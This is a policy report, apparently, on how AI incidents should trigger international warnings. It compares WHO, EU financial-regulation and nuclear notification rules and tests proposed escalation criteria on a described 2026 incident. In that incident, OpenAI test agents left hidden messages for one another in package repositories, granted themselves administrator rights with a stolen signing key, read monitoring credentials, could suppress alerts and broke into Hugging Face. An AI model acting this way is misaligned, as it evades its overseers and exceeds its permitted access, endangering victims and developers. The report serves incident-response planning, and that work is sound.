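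An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that he could have declared the emergency by 22 January, about a week earlier than he did. The panel was more critical of February 2020, which it called a lost month in which many governments waited to see what would happen. This delay mattered more than the late declaration. A warning is only useful if governments have agreed beforehand how they will respond, and few had.

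The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*, for a disease that has spread widely or threatens to, is likely to overwhelm health systems, causes serious social or economic disruption, and needs a coordinated response across whole governments. A hesitant committee still has no lower level to declare, as in January 2020.

The amendments also showed how fragile such an arrangement is. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject them (WHO, 2024). The United States did so the day before, arguing that the amended Regulations could let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text does not support this, because the Director-General can still only recommend measures. The United States then left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and it is at best unclear whether the older version of the Regulations still binds it. The country with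 most of the world's AI computing power has thus left the organization that runs the best-developed alarm system, and an AI alarm would have to overcome the same suspicion. There would be less reason for that suspicion if the alarm were purely advisory and clearly separate from any power to order a halt.

### Why early reporters may be punished

On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus to the WHO, which named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States were following. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in a sample taken on 19 November, five days before South Africa's report. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in gene sequencing.

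The Regulations are supposed to prevent this. A state's measures against other countries must be no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives that give the same protection, and a state that significantly disrupts traffic must inform the WHO within 48 hours, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026). But there is no penalty for ignoring these rules, so a minister deciding whether to ban flights from Johannesburg is far more afraid of voters at home than of breaking them.

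A state that reports early therefore suffers losses at once, while the warning mostly benefits others. A state that looks less carefully finds less to report and avoids those losses. Even an honest government has a reason to extend its assessment by a few days, and it can do so because the assessment period has no time limit.

AI developers have much the same incentives. A developer that reports a runaway agent may lose customers, face lawsuits and see foreign governments block its products, while a competitor that keeps poor logs has nothing to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. Governments are also somewhat reluctant to report incidents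 when their countries' companies dominate the market.

Confidentiality is one remedy. The WHO generally does not share a government's notification with other states until it declares an emergency or certain other conditions apply. The government can therefore ask for advice without immediately losing tourism, but other states cannot prepare. This may be tolerable for a disease that takes days to infect the next person, but AI agents can move to another network in an hour. A better compromise for AI might be to share the technical traces of an attack immediately and withhold the name of the company that supplied them.

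International aviation rules go further, requiring accident investigators to focus on preventing further accidents and not on assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this essential to airlines' high rate of reporting near misses. This approach would be harder to adopt for AI, where a developer may have been reckless and victims will want compensation. States could still agree that for the first few days they will restrict only the affected model, not everything its developer sells. They would be most likely to keep such a promise if each had its own companies to protect.

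### Eight criteria for AI

The most detailed attempt to write an AI counterpart to Annex 2 is in the same paper by Gomez and colleagues, who work with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the think tank The Future Society. They narrowed 27 possible factors to eight criteria, which an assessor checks in order.

1. *Cause.* Was AI a causal factor? If the evidence is weak, the case stays open while people look for more.
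2. *Scope.* Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? The framework proposes no exclusions.
3. *Immediate triggers.* Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
5. *Severity.* Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
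6. *Spread.* Has the harm crossed borders, or does stopping it require action in another country?
7. *Irreversibility.* Will permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. *Near miss.* Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a weakness that other systems may share?

The decision has three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means mobilising an international response, *alert* means passing on information or offering support, and *discard* means taking no international action. An immediate trigger, severe harm or irreversible damage with effects abroad leads to escalation. Cross-border spread can lead to escalation or an alert, depending on whether containment requires another country's help and whether the harm is reversible. A near miss leads only to an alert.

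The immediate triggers correspond to the four diseases that states must always report. They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmation that the copy is contained; and a developer's lack of "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system or network of agents. None of them requires confirmed harm, because a developer that waited for proof would report too late. It can see that someone has copied its weights, but not what the thief does with them six months later in another country.

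The time allowed for linking incidents depends on what they have in common. It is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or software component, 60 for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. The longer periods are needed because patterns across several companies take longer to notice. A single developer can easily find only the first kind of link, since the others require a body that sees everyone's reports.

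Assessors rate irreversibility with a number *D*, from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can), at each of four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for the later stages too. First reports rarely support a precise figure, so assessors base the initial decision on the worst value consistent with the evidence, then lower it as they learn more. This is sensible because a country can call off an unnecessary response more easily than it can make up for losing the first day of a necessary one.

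### How ten incidents came out

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents, with variations.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese state-linked spying with the help of Claude Code, a coding tool; Grok's sexualised images of real people; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian military intelligence influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted online to contaminate AI training data |
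| Alert (2) | An exposed database of the agent platform Moltbook; an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; a Canadian school shooter whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but not reported to the police |

The criteria worked best for distinct events with an identifiable cause, such as the spying campaign. The Moltbook case shows why an alert is useful as well as a full escalation. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was modest because they reported the hole and the company closed it within hours, but criminals could have used the same tokens to take over agents with access to people's money.

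The decision to discard the military case is less convincing. The test treated the targeting systems as out of scope, even though the framework excludes no field of use and the estimated severity was 5, the highest level. The paper suggests that a future version could refer such cases to defence channels. There is similar doubt about discarding the ricin plot, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part and the first criterion seems to call for keeping such a case open.

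The severity scale also failed in two of the cases that most needed it. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, and roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category, because the scale measures deaths, money and physical damage much better than distress or humiliation. Both escalated because they crossed borders. Elsewhere the paper says the Grok images met the severity criterion once their harm was added up, so its designers seem to have applied the criterion in two ways.

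Ten incidents chosen to probe difficult cases cannot establish an error rate, and the people who wrote the criteria also scored the incidents. A fairer test would be to give officials in several countries the same facts and compare their answers. Annex 2's four questions leave less room for disagreement than eight criteria with 21 questions in total.

The test is more persuasive about what existing rules miss. Comparing its results with the European and Californian reporting rules, the paper identifies four design faults:

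- *Waiting for confirmed harm.* The developer often sees the dangerous event but not its consequences.
- *Judging each incident alone.* A million small harms then never add up to a large one.
- *Using legal terms that nobody can measure quickly.* An engineer on night duty cannot determine whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- *Treating a lasting condition as an event.* Psychological harm to chatbot users has no start date, so a rule either sounds the alarm permanently or never.

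*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, recommends treating ongoing harms such as deepfakes the way banks treat fraud. Banks expect some losses every month and raise the alarm when losses rise well above the usual level. The paper therefore calls for agreed baselines for these harms. This would stop developers from each setting their own, but somebody would have to decide how many chatbot users in crisis count as normal, and few officials will want to put that number in writing.

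### Counting customers and euros

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) relies more on numbers. It covers computer failures and attacks at banks, insurers and other financial firms. An incident can count as *major*, and so reportable to the supervisor, only if it affects a critical service. It must then usually pass at least two further thresholds. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, these include:

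- more than 10 per cent of clients affected, or more than 100,000;
- a duration of over 24 hours;
- effects in two or more member states;
- costs of over €100,000.

A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss is enough by itself once a critical service is affected.

A firm must also treat several smaller incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria within six months. It must check for such patterns every month. The AI framework allows only 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause. OpenAI's agents first used the company's package server, Artifactory, to leave messages for one another in May. A 30-day window ending on 20 July would have included the alarms of 27 June and 5 July but missed everything from May, which a six-month window would have included.

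DORA's thresholds are low, and a bank employee can check them at any hour without consulting a lawyer. California's AI law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The difference is reasonable because DORA reports go to a supervisor who expects many of them, while several governments would not mobilise over €100,000. For AI incidents, thresholds as low as DORA's could suit an alert but not an escalation.

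The duration threshold is the weakest one for AI. The July agents at Hugging Face needed under 13 hours, so a 24-hour threshold would have been met only after the worst had happened. Speed of spread would be a better measure. Epidemiologists use the time cases take to double, and security firms use *breakout time*, the interval between an attacker's first intrusion and first move to another machine.

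### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The July attack shows how much the decision depends on what the assessor knows. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system of unknown origin had taken some internal data and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that developers around the world download from it.

By the end of 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face knew that the agents were OpenAI's and that agents had gained administrator control of parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. According to OpenAI, its responders had deleted 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages.

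The first comparison uses the questions of Annex 2, with "public health" removed and "travel or trade" replaced by access to AI services.

| Annex 2 question, adapted | 16 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Doubtful; limited data taken | Yes; the agents had also taken over parts of their developer's network |
| Is the event unusual? | Yes; AI agents ran the whole attack | Yes |
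| Could it spread across borders? | Yes; the operator is unknown and may strike anywhere | Yes, until OpenAI confirms that every copy has stopped |
| Might other countries block the service or model? | Unlikely; nobody knows which to block | Possibly; OpenAI sells worldwide |
| **Result** | **Notify** | **Notify** |

The answer is the same on both days. Not knowing who the attacker is counts towards notification, because an unknown attacker is unusual and hard to confine to one country. The last question needs care because Annex 2 treats enquiries from the international press as a sign that restrictions may follow, and by that standard the answer would be yes for almost any well-publicised hack.

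The eight criteria produce a different result.

| Criterion | 16 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Included | Included |
| Immediate triggers | Cannot tell; the developer is unknown | Yes, on a cautious reading; OpenAI has not confirmed control |
| Pattern | None known | Yes; linked to the alarms of 27 June and 5 July |
| Severity | Probably level 2 or 3 | Probably still below 4 |
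| Spread | No confirmed harm in two countries | The same; OpenAI can stop the agents without foreign help |
| Irreversibility | No known lasting effect abroad | No known lasting effect abroad |
| Near miss | Yes; tampering with public models could have reached users everywhere | Yes |
| **Result** | **Alert** | **Escalate** |

The answer changes because of the trigger for loss of control, specifically the word "confirmed". OpenAI's agents had used a stolen signing key to issue themselves new administrator rights on 19 July, and the company did not report the model family shut down until 23 July. The trigger also covers networks of agents, which fits this case well. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research later counted about 1,200 agents on the secret message board, some 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. One could argue that OpenAI never lost control, because it owned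 the servers and could switch them off, but the cautious reading, that it had lost control, seems right for 20 July. If an assessor rejected that reading, the remaining criteria would again lead to an alert.

On 16 July, by contrast, an assessor could not have answered the question about the developer's control. The framework allows only yes or no, and an assessor who treats "unknown" as "no" will move on to the milder criteria when the least is known. It would be safer to treat an unidentified developer as one without confirmed control if the system is capable and not yet contained. That rule would have led to escalation on 16 July, but it would also cause many more escalations over ordinary criminals who use AI agents.

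The change on 20 July was also visible only to the two companies. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that day, still described an attack by an unidentified agent system. A government office that relied on public reports would have reached the same result as on 16 July. Anyone with OpenAI's internal records could have asked the question about control as early as 5 July, after the break-in at the package server. OpenAI had taken the server offline and might honestly have answered that it was in control. If it had answered that it had lost control, that would have raised the alarm six days before the agents reached Hugging Face's own servers.

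New facts could change the results again. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used four accounts at four other services during the incident. If any of the account owners lived abroad and had suffered harm, the incident would also have qualified for escalation under the criterion on spread.

With hindsight, the incident did not need a full international mobilisation on 20 July because OpenAI could stop its agents on its own servers, but other governments needed a warning. Australia, for example, did not yet know about the Medicare breach. An alert to every country, with a request to search its logs for such agents, might have led Australia to discover the breach weeks earlier, although the Medicare agent came from a different task and may have left different traces.

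### False alarms and missed alarms

How readily to raise an alarm depends on how much harm a missed incident does compared with a false alarm. If missing a severe incident does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance that the incident is severe exceeds about 1 per cent. But at a probability of 1 per cent, 99 alarms out of 100 will be false. Officials who respond to 99 false alarms may not respond to the real one, and this risk rises with every false alarm, so the calculation understates the harm that false alarms do.

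The WHO has both overreacted and responded too late. It declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, but the disease turned out milder than feared. Governments were left with unused vaccines, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. In 2014 it did not declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until 8 August, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then. Some observers believe the criticism after 2009 had made the WHO more hesitant. The late response to Ebola was a far more serious mistake because it led to deaths rather than wasted money on vaccines.

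More levels can make a false alarm less disruptive, though the evidence from experience is mixed. Gomez and colleagues note that in 2018 the humanitarian agencies replaced three levels of emergency with a single decision to scale up or not. A yes-or-no decision prevents arguments over whether a disaster belongs on level two or level three, but it also makes people reluctant to declare an emergency, as the WHO's committee was in January 2020. For AI, two levels seem enough. An alert would require recipients to spend an hour searching logs, so a duty officer could send one on a modest suspicion. An escalation, which wakes ministers and may lead to a shutdown, should require either one of the immediate triggers or good evidence of severe or spreading harm.

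Uncertainty about whether AI is involved is a poor reason to delay an alert, because recipients can look for stolen credentials and unusual traffic either way. There is more reason to delay escalation, because AI developers and compute providers can do little about an attack that does not use their systems.

Alerts should also expire automatically. The WHO's recommendations lapse after three months, which suits an epidemic. An AI alert could lapse after 72 hours unless the sender renews it with new evidence. A mistaken alert would then expire without anyone having to withdraw it publicly.

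## Tell the authorities and the other companies

A warning has to reach people who can act on it. The AI reporting laws in force in December 2026 only partly provide for this. They require developers to inform a public office, usually in a single jurisdiction and often only after the harm has occurred. None requires developers to warn foreign governments, compute providers or other developers whose systems may be affected next.

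### Who must report what, and how fast

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI system has escaped its control, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), so reporting duties come from state law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

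| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Who reports to whom | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" of four kinds, three of which require harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
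| RAISE Act (New York) | No; from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Serious incidents" and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
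| Code of practice, Commitment 9 (EU) | Yes, for companies that have signed it | Signatories, to the same offices | Serious incidents, with causes and remedies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois will have a similar law from the beginning of 2027, also with a 72-hour deadline. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that New York's reports will go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. That department already receives reports of cyber attacks from banks, also within 72 hours.

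The European code has the most detailed timetable. A first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense in an emergency, because a break-in is more likely to spread. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

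### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

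Under this law, a developer therefore does not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. The law's section on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also covers a theft that leads to property damage. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that meet the narrower definition, so it does not cover a theft that has hurt no one. It would cover a runaway agent that is about to injure someone for the first time only if the agent had also deceived its developer.

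Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which New York and Illinois largely share. In one of these breakouts, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public about it almost two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

European law is vaguer, which helped the regulator in the only case so far. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although the attack may not have been a "serious incident" because it had not killed or injured anyone or disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. A developer that is unsure whether it must report may prefer to do so, at least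 when the regulator can ask questions afterwards.

Even a report filed on time may not reach the government affected. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had counted under SB 53, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the California government. The state's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general may pass such a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments or companies, so the Australian government would have had to rely on a US federal official to pass on the news. The only other report under the law is an annual summary, which starts in 2027 and omits the developers' names.

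Anyone, including a victim, can report an incident to California through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have done so on 16 July, but it would have had to explain why the incident met the definition without knowing which model had attacked it. Compute providers may also report, though the law does not require them to.

The penalties for failing to report are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company may well lose less money by paying the fine than by filing a report that it expects to drive away a large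 customer.

Chinese developers also report to their own authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require them to remove and report unlawful AI-generated content, but the rules are about information control and do not directly address catastrophic risks. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, told the Institute that it also has a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular kinds of risk.

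### What the developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of six developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, usually before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. *Incident response* is containing an incident and recovering from it. OpenAI's notice to the AI Office was incident reporting, and stopping the test runs was incident response. If OpenAI had told Google in June that its agents were leaving one another messages, that would have been information sharing.

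The Forum is right that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond. An office can collect reports without having anyone on duty at night. But the Forum's scheme has no obvious place for an urgent warning to companies that may be attacked next. Such a warning is part of the response, but it has to go through the channels companies use to share information.

For the Forum's members, that channel is an agreement they signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

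- *vulnerabilities*, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards;
- *threats*, meaning attempts to gain access to AI models or manipulate them;
- *capabilities of concern*, such as help with biological weapons, hacking skills and a model's ability to act on its own.

The second category of threats covers attacks on AI models, but an AI model carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A member could probably still report such an attack as a capability of concern. Recipients may use shared information to better detect threats, so they could search their logs for a suspicious server name. However, the permitted use called "incident response" covers only preparing plans in advance.

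The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. This has reportedly helped them make their models safer. The update gives no figures and no example of a warning during a live incident, so it is not evidence that the channel would work within hours.

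Hugging Face, the cloud company Modal, xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers are outside the Forum. Its members Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services outside China, so the Forum reaches much of the world's rented computing power, provided that the staff who receive a warning about models pass it to those who run the data centres. It does not reach Oracle, CoreWeave, Alibaba Cloud or the many smaller providers. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. For emergencies, starting with compute providers and the hosts of open-weight models would be more useful, since they can cut off a system that its developer cannot reach.

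The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The warning is plausible, though it comes from the companies that would have to report. A law can avoid the problem by making the incident itself trigger the duty. A developer that loses control of a model then has to report it whether or not it has told its competitors, so withholding the information from them doesn't help it avoid reporting.

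### The American centre that is still a plan

Banks, hospitals and power companies in the United States have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which members warn one another and the government about attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a draft memo on how to set it up was still circulating among government departments. Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no date for its completion and spoke of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

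In October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, but announced no new duty (Campus Technology, *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting*, 2026). CISA, which has the closest working relationship with infrastructure operators, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) fear that the group could struggle without CISA.

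For now, companies can use a voluntary playbook from CISA (2025) to share information about AI security incidents with the agency and its partners, some of them abroad. An AI-ISAC would add a permanent membership and staff, but it is meant to serve American infrastructure, so a hospital in Lima would still depend on an American official deciding to pass on a warning.

### What the nuclear convention requires

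Governments have written a notification treaty quickly before. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later.

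This was possible because the drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985, and because the treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect. A government could begin similar guidelines for AI now by drafting and testing a notification form before anyone agrees to be bound by it.

The Convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country where it happens must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, along with the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It may contact those states directly, so the duty does not depend on a UN body. It must then supply whatever it has on:

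- the facility involved and the assumed or established cause;
- the amount and composition of the release, and its likely behaviour;
- the weather, and measurements of radiation;
- protective measures taken or planned.

The state must also update this information at suitable intervals and answer requests for more. The phrase "assumed or established" is worth borrowing because it lets a state send a guess about the cause, as long as the guess is labeled as one.

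The Convention nevertheless gives states considerable room to stay silent. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened decides whether the release could matter to other states. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. Nobody can inspect a state that denies an accident, and there is no penalty for a false denial. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its nuclear plants had released it, and no state sent a notification. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the Convention did not require one.

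Neighbouring countries knew about the ruthenium because they could measure it. AI agents leave nothing similar for outsiders to measure, as the Medicare breach showed. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore need clearer triggers than the nuclear one, such as the loss of a model's weights or of control over the model. It would also need to give outsiders some access to developers' logs.

### What the first message should contain

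California requires four items in an incident report: the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance. This is enough to open a file, but the recipient learns nothing about what to look for or do. The company must also make a legal argument for why the event qualifies when its engineers may still be guessing about what happened.

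A warning should let a duty officer who has never heard of the incident start work within minutes. The example is a hypothetical warning that OpenAI could have sent to other companies and to governments' focal points on the evening of 20 July.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | OpenAI security desk. To check that this message is genuine, call the number on your emergency contact list. |
| Known | Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from one of our tests broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of parts of our own network. We began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC that day. |
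| Suspected or unknown | The agents may have used accounts at other services. We have not confirmed that every copy has stopped. |
| What we ask of you | Search your logs since 7 July for the attached server name, storage account and fingerprints of stolen credentials. Isolate any machine that matches, but do not wipe it. Call us with the result, even if you find nothing. |
| Who may see this | Security staff and government focal points. Please do not publish it before our statement tomorrow. |
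| Next message | 08:00 UTC on 21 July, even if nothing has changed. |

The sender should separate facts from suspicions because recipients will repeat the message to people who have not read it. If "may have used accounts at other services" reaches ministers as "has hacked other services", somebody may block a harmless company. The message promises an update at a fixed time partly so that dozens of worried recipients do not phone the people trying to stop the agents.

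The sender should tailor requests to each recipient. A compute provider can look for a customer's machine that matches the traces and preserve its contents. A government can warn its hospitals and power companies, and avoid accusing anyone until the next message. A victim needs to know which passwords to replace first. The sender should call as well as write, because an email can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did.

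### Secrecy, lawsuits and the share price

Companies have reasons to hesitate before reporting an incident. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 of these cases publicly. Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as Boone notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

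A company lawyer could conclude from this that anything the company admits may be used against it in a legal complaint. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and the gap between 80 and 27 is presumably part of his case. Staying silent also carries legal risk, though that risk comes later and a worried executive may discount it.

The best compromise is probably to bar courts from using a prompt warning as evidence against its sender, while still letting investigators establish the same facts from logs and witnesses. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share certain technical traces of cyber attacks, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced a council in which companies could discuss incidents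 with legal protection. The new council lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish a warning than not to send one privately to the authorities and other companies. A description of how the agents broke in could help others do the same before anyone has repaired the flaw, so the first message should list traces to search for and leave out the method. The AI system may also be monitoring the company's messages. In July the agents had read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and a company in that position should assume they can read its email too. It needs telephones and a message service that do not run on its own network.

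A warning can also lead to insider trading. If 50 companies learn that a developer has lost control of its main product, some of their employees could sell shares in the developer or its suppliers before the public knows. The recipients should agree beforehand not to trade on warnings, and the sender should publish a short statement soon after sending one. Waiting a day seems defensible while responders fix the vulnerability, but a delay of a month would mostly protect the company.

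The Frontier Model Forum raises a different objection to speed, which is that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company has already found the root cause. That is a good reason to give investigators weeks for the full report, but not to delay the first message, which doesn't have to identify the cause. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has since apologised to Australia for waiting to finish its internal investigation instead of sharing preliminary findings sooner. A sensible rule would be to send the first message as soon as the sender has one trace that somebody else can search for, and the two companies had at least three such traces on 20 July.

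## Warn a rival power

An Australian duty officer who receives a warning about American AI agents will probably believe it and start searching. A Chinese officer may first ask whether the agents were really out of control, and what Washington gains by saying so. An American officer would have the same doubts about a warning from Beijing. The two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power, so at least one of them will be involved in many severe incidents. They need a way to warn each other that works despite this suspicion.

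### Accidents that look like attacks

Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face in July. The bank would have seen a skilled, automated attack with traces leading to American servers, and Chinese officials might well have suspected American intelligence. OpenAI could not have corrected them for eleven days, because it did not know its agents were responsible. Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, warned in May that governments could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China.

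The United States and China have since become more suspicious of each other. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. They said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

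The sender of a warning also takes a risk. If Washington warns Beijing that someone has stolen a model's weights, Beijing learns that a copy is in circulation and may try to obtain it. A description of a break-in also reveals what the model can do and which defences failed. Chinese developers have another reason not to report incidents. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese developer that reported a runaway model in a rented data centre in Malaysia might lose access to it.

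A government warning a rival can leave out the model's abilities and the method of attack, which it might share with an ally, but it has to explain more about its intentions. It should state that no government agency directed the system, what it is doing to stop the attack, and when it expects the attack to end. Although the rival cannot check whether an agency was involved, it can see whether the attack ends at about the stated time.

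### Lines that nobody answered

The two governments already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Neither has worked well under pressure, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Elmgren and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Americans called on the hotline both times, and nobody answered.

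Officials have to arrange a call on the defence link 48 hours ahead. The July agents took over groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, less than a third of that time.

China also left the defence link unused in two recent crises. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related series of military talks. In February 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and China's defence minister declined a call that the Pentagon requested just after an American fighter shot the balloon down.

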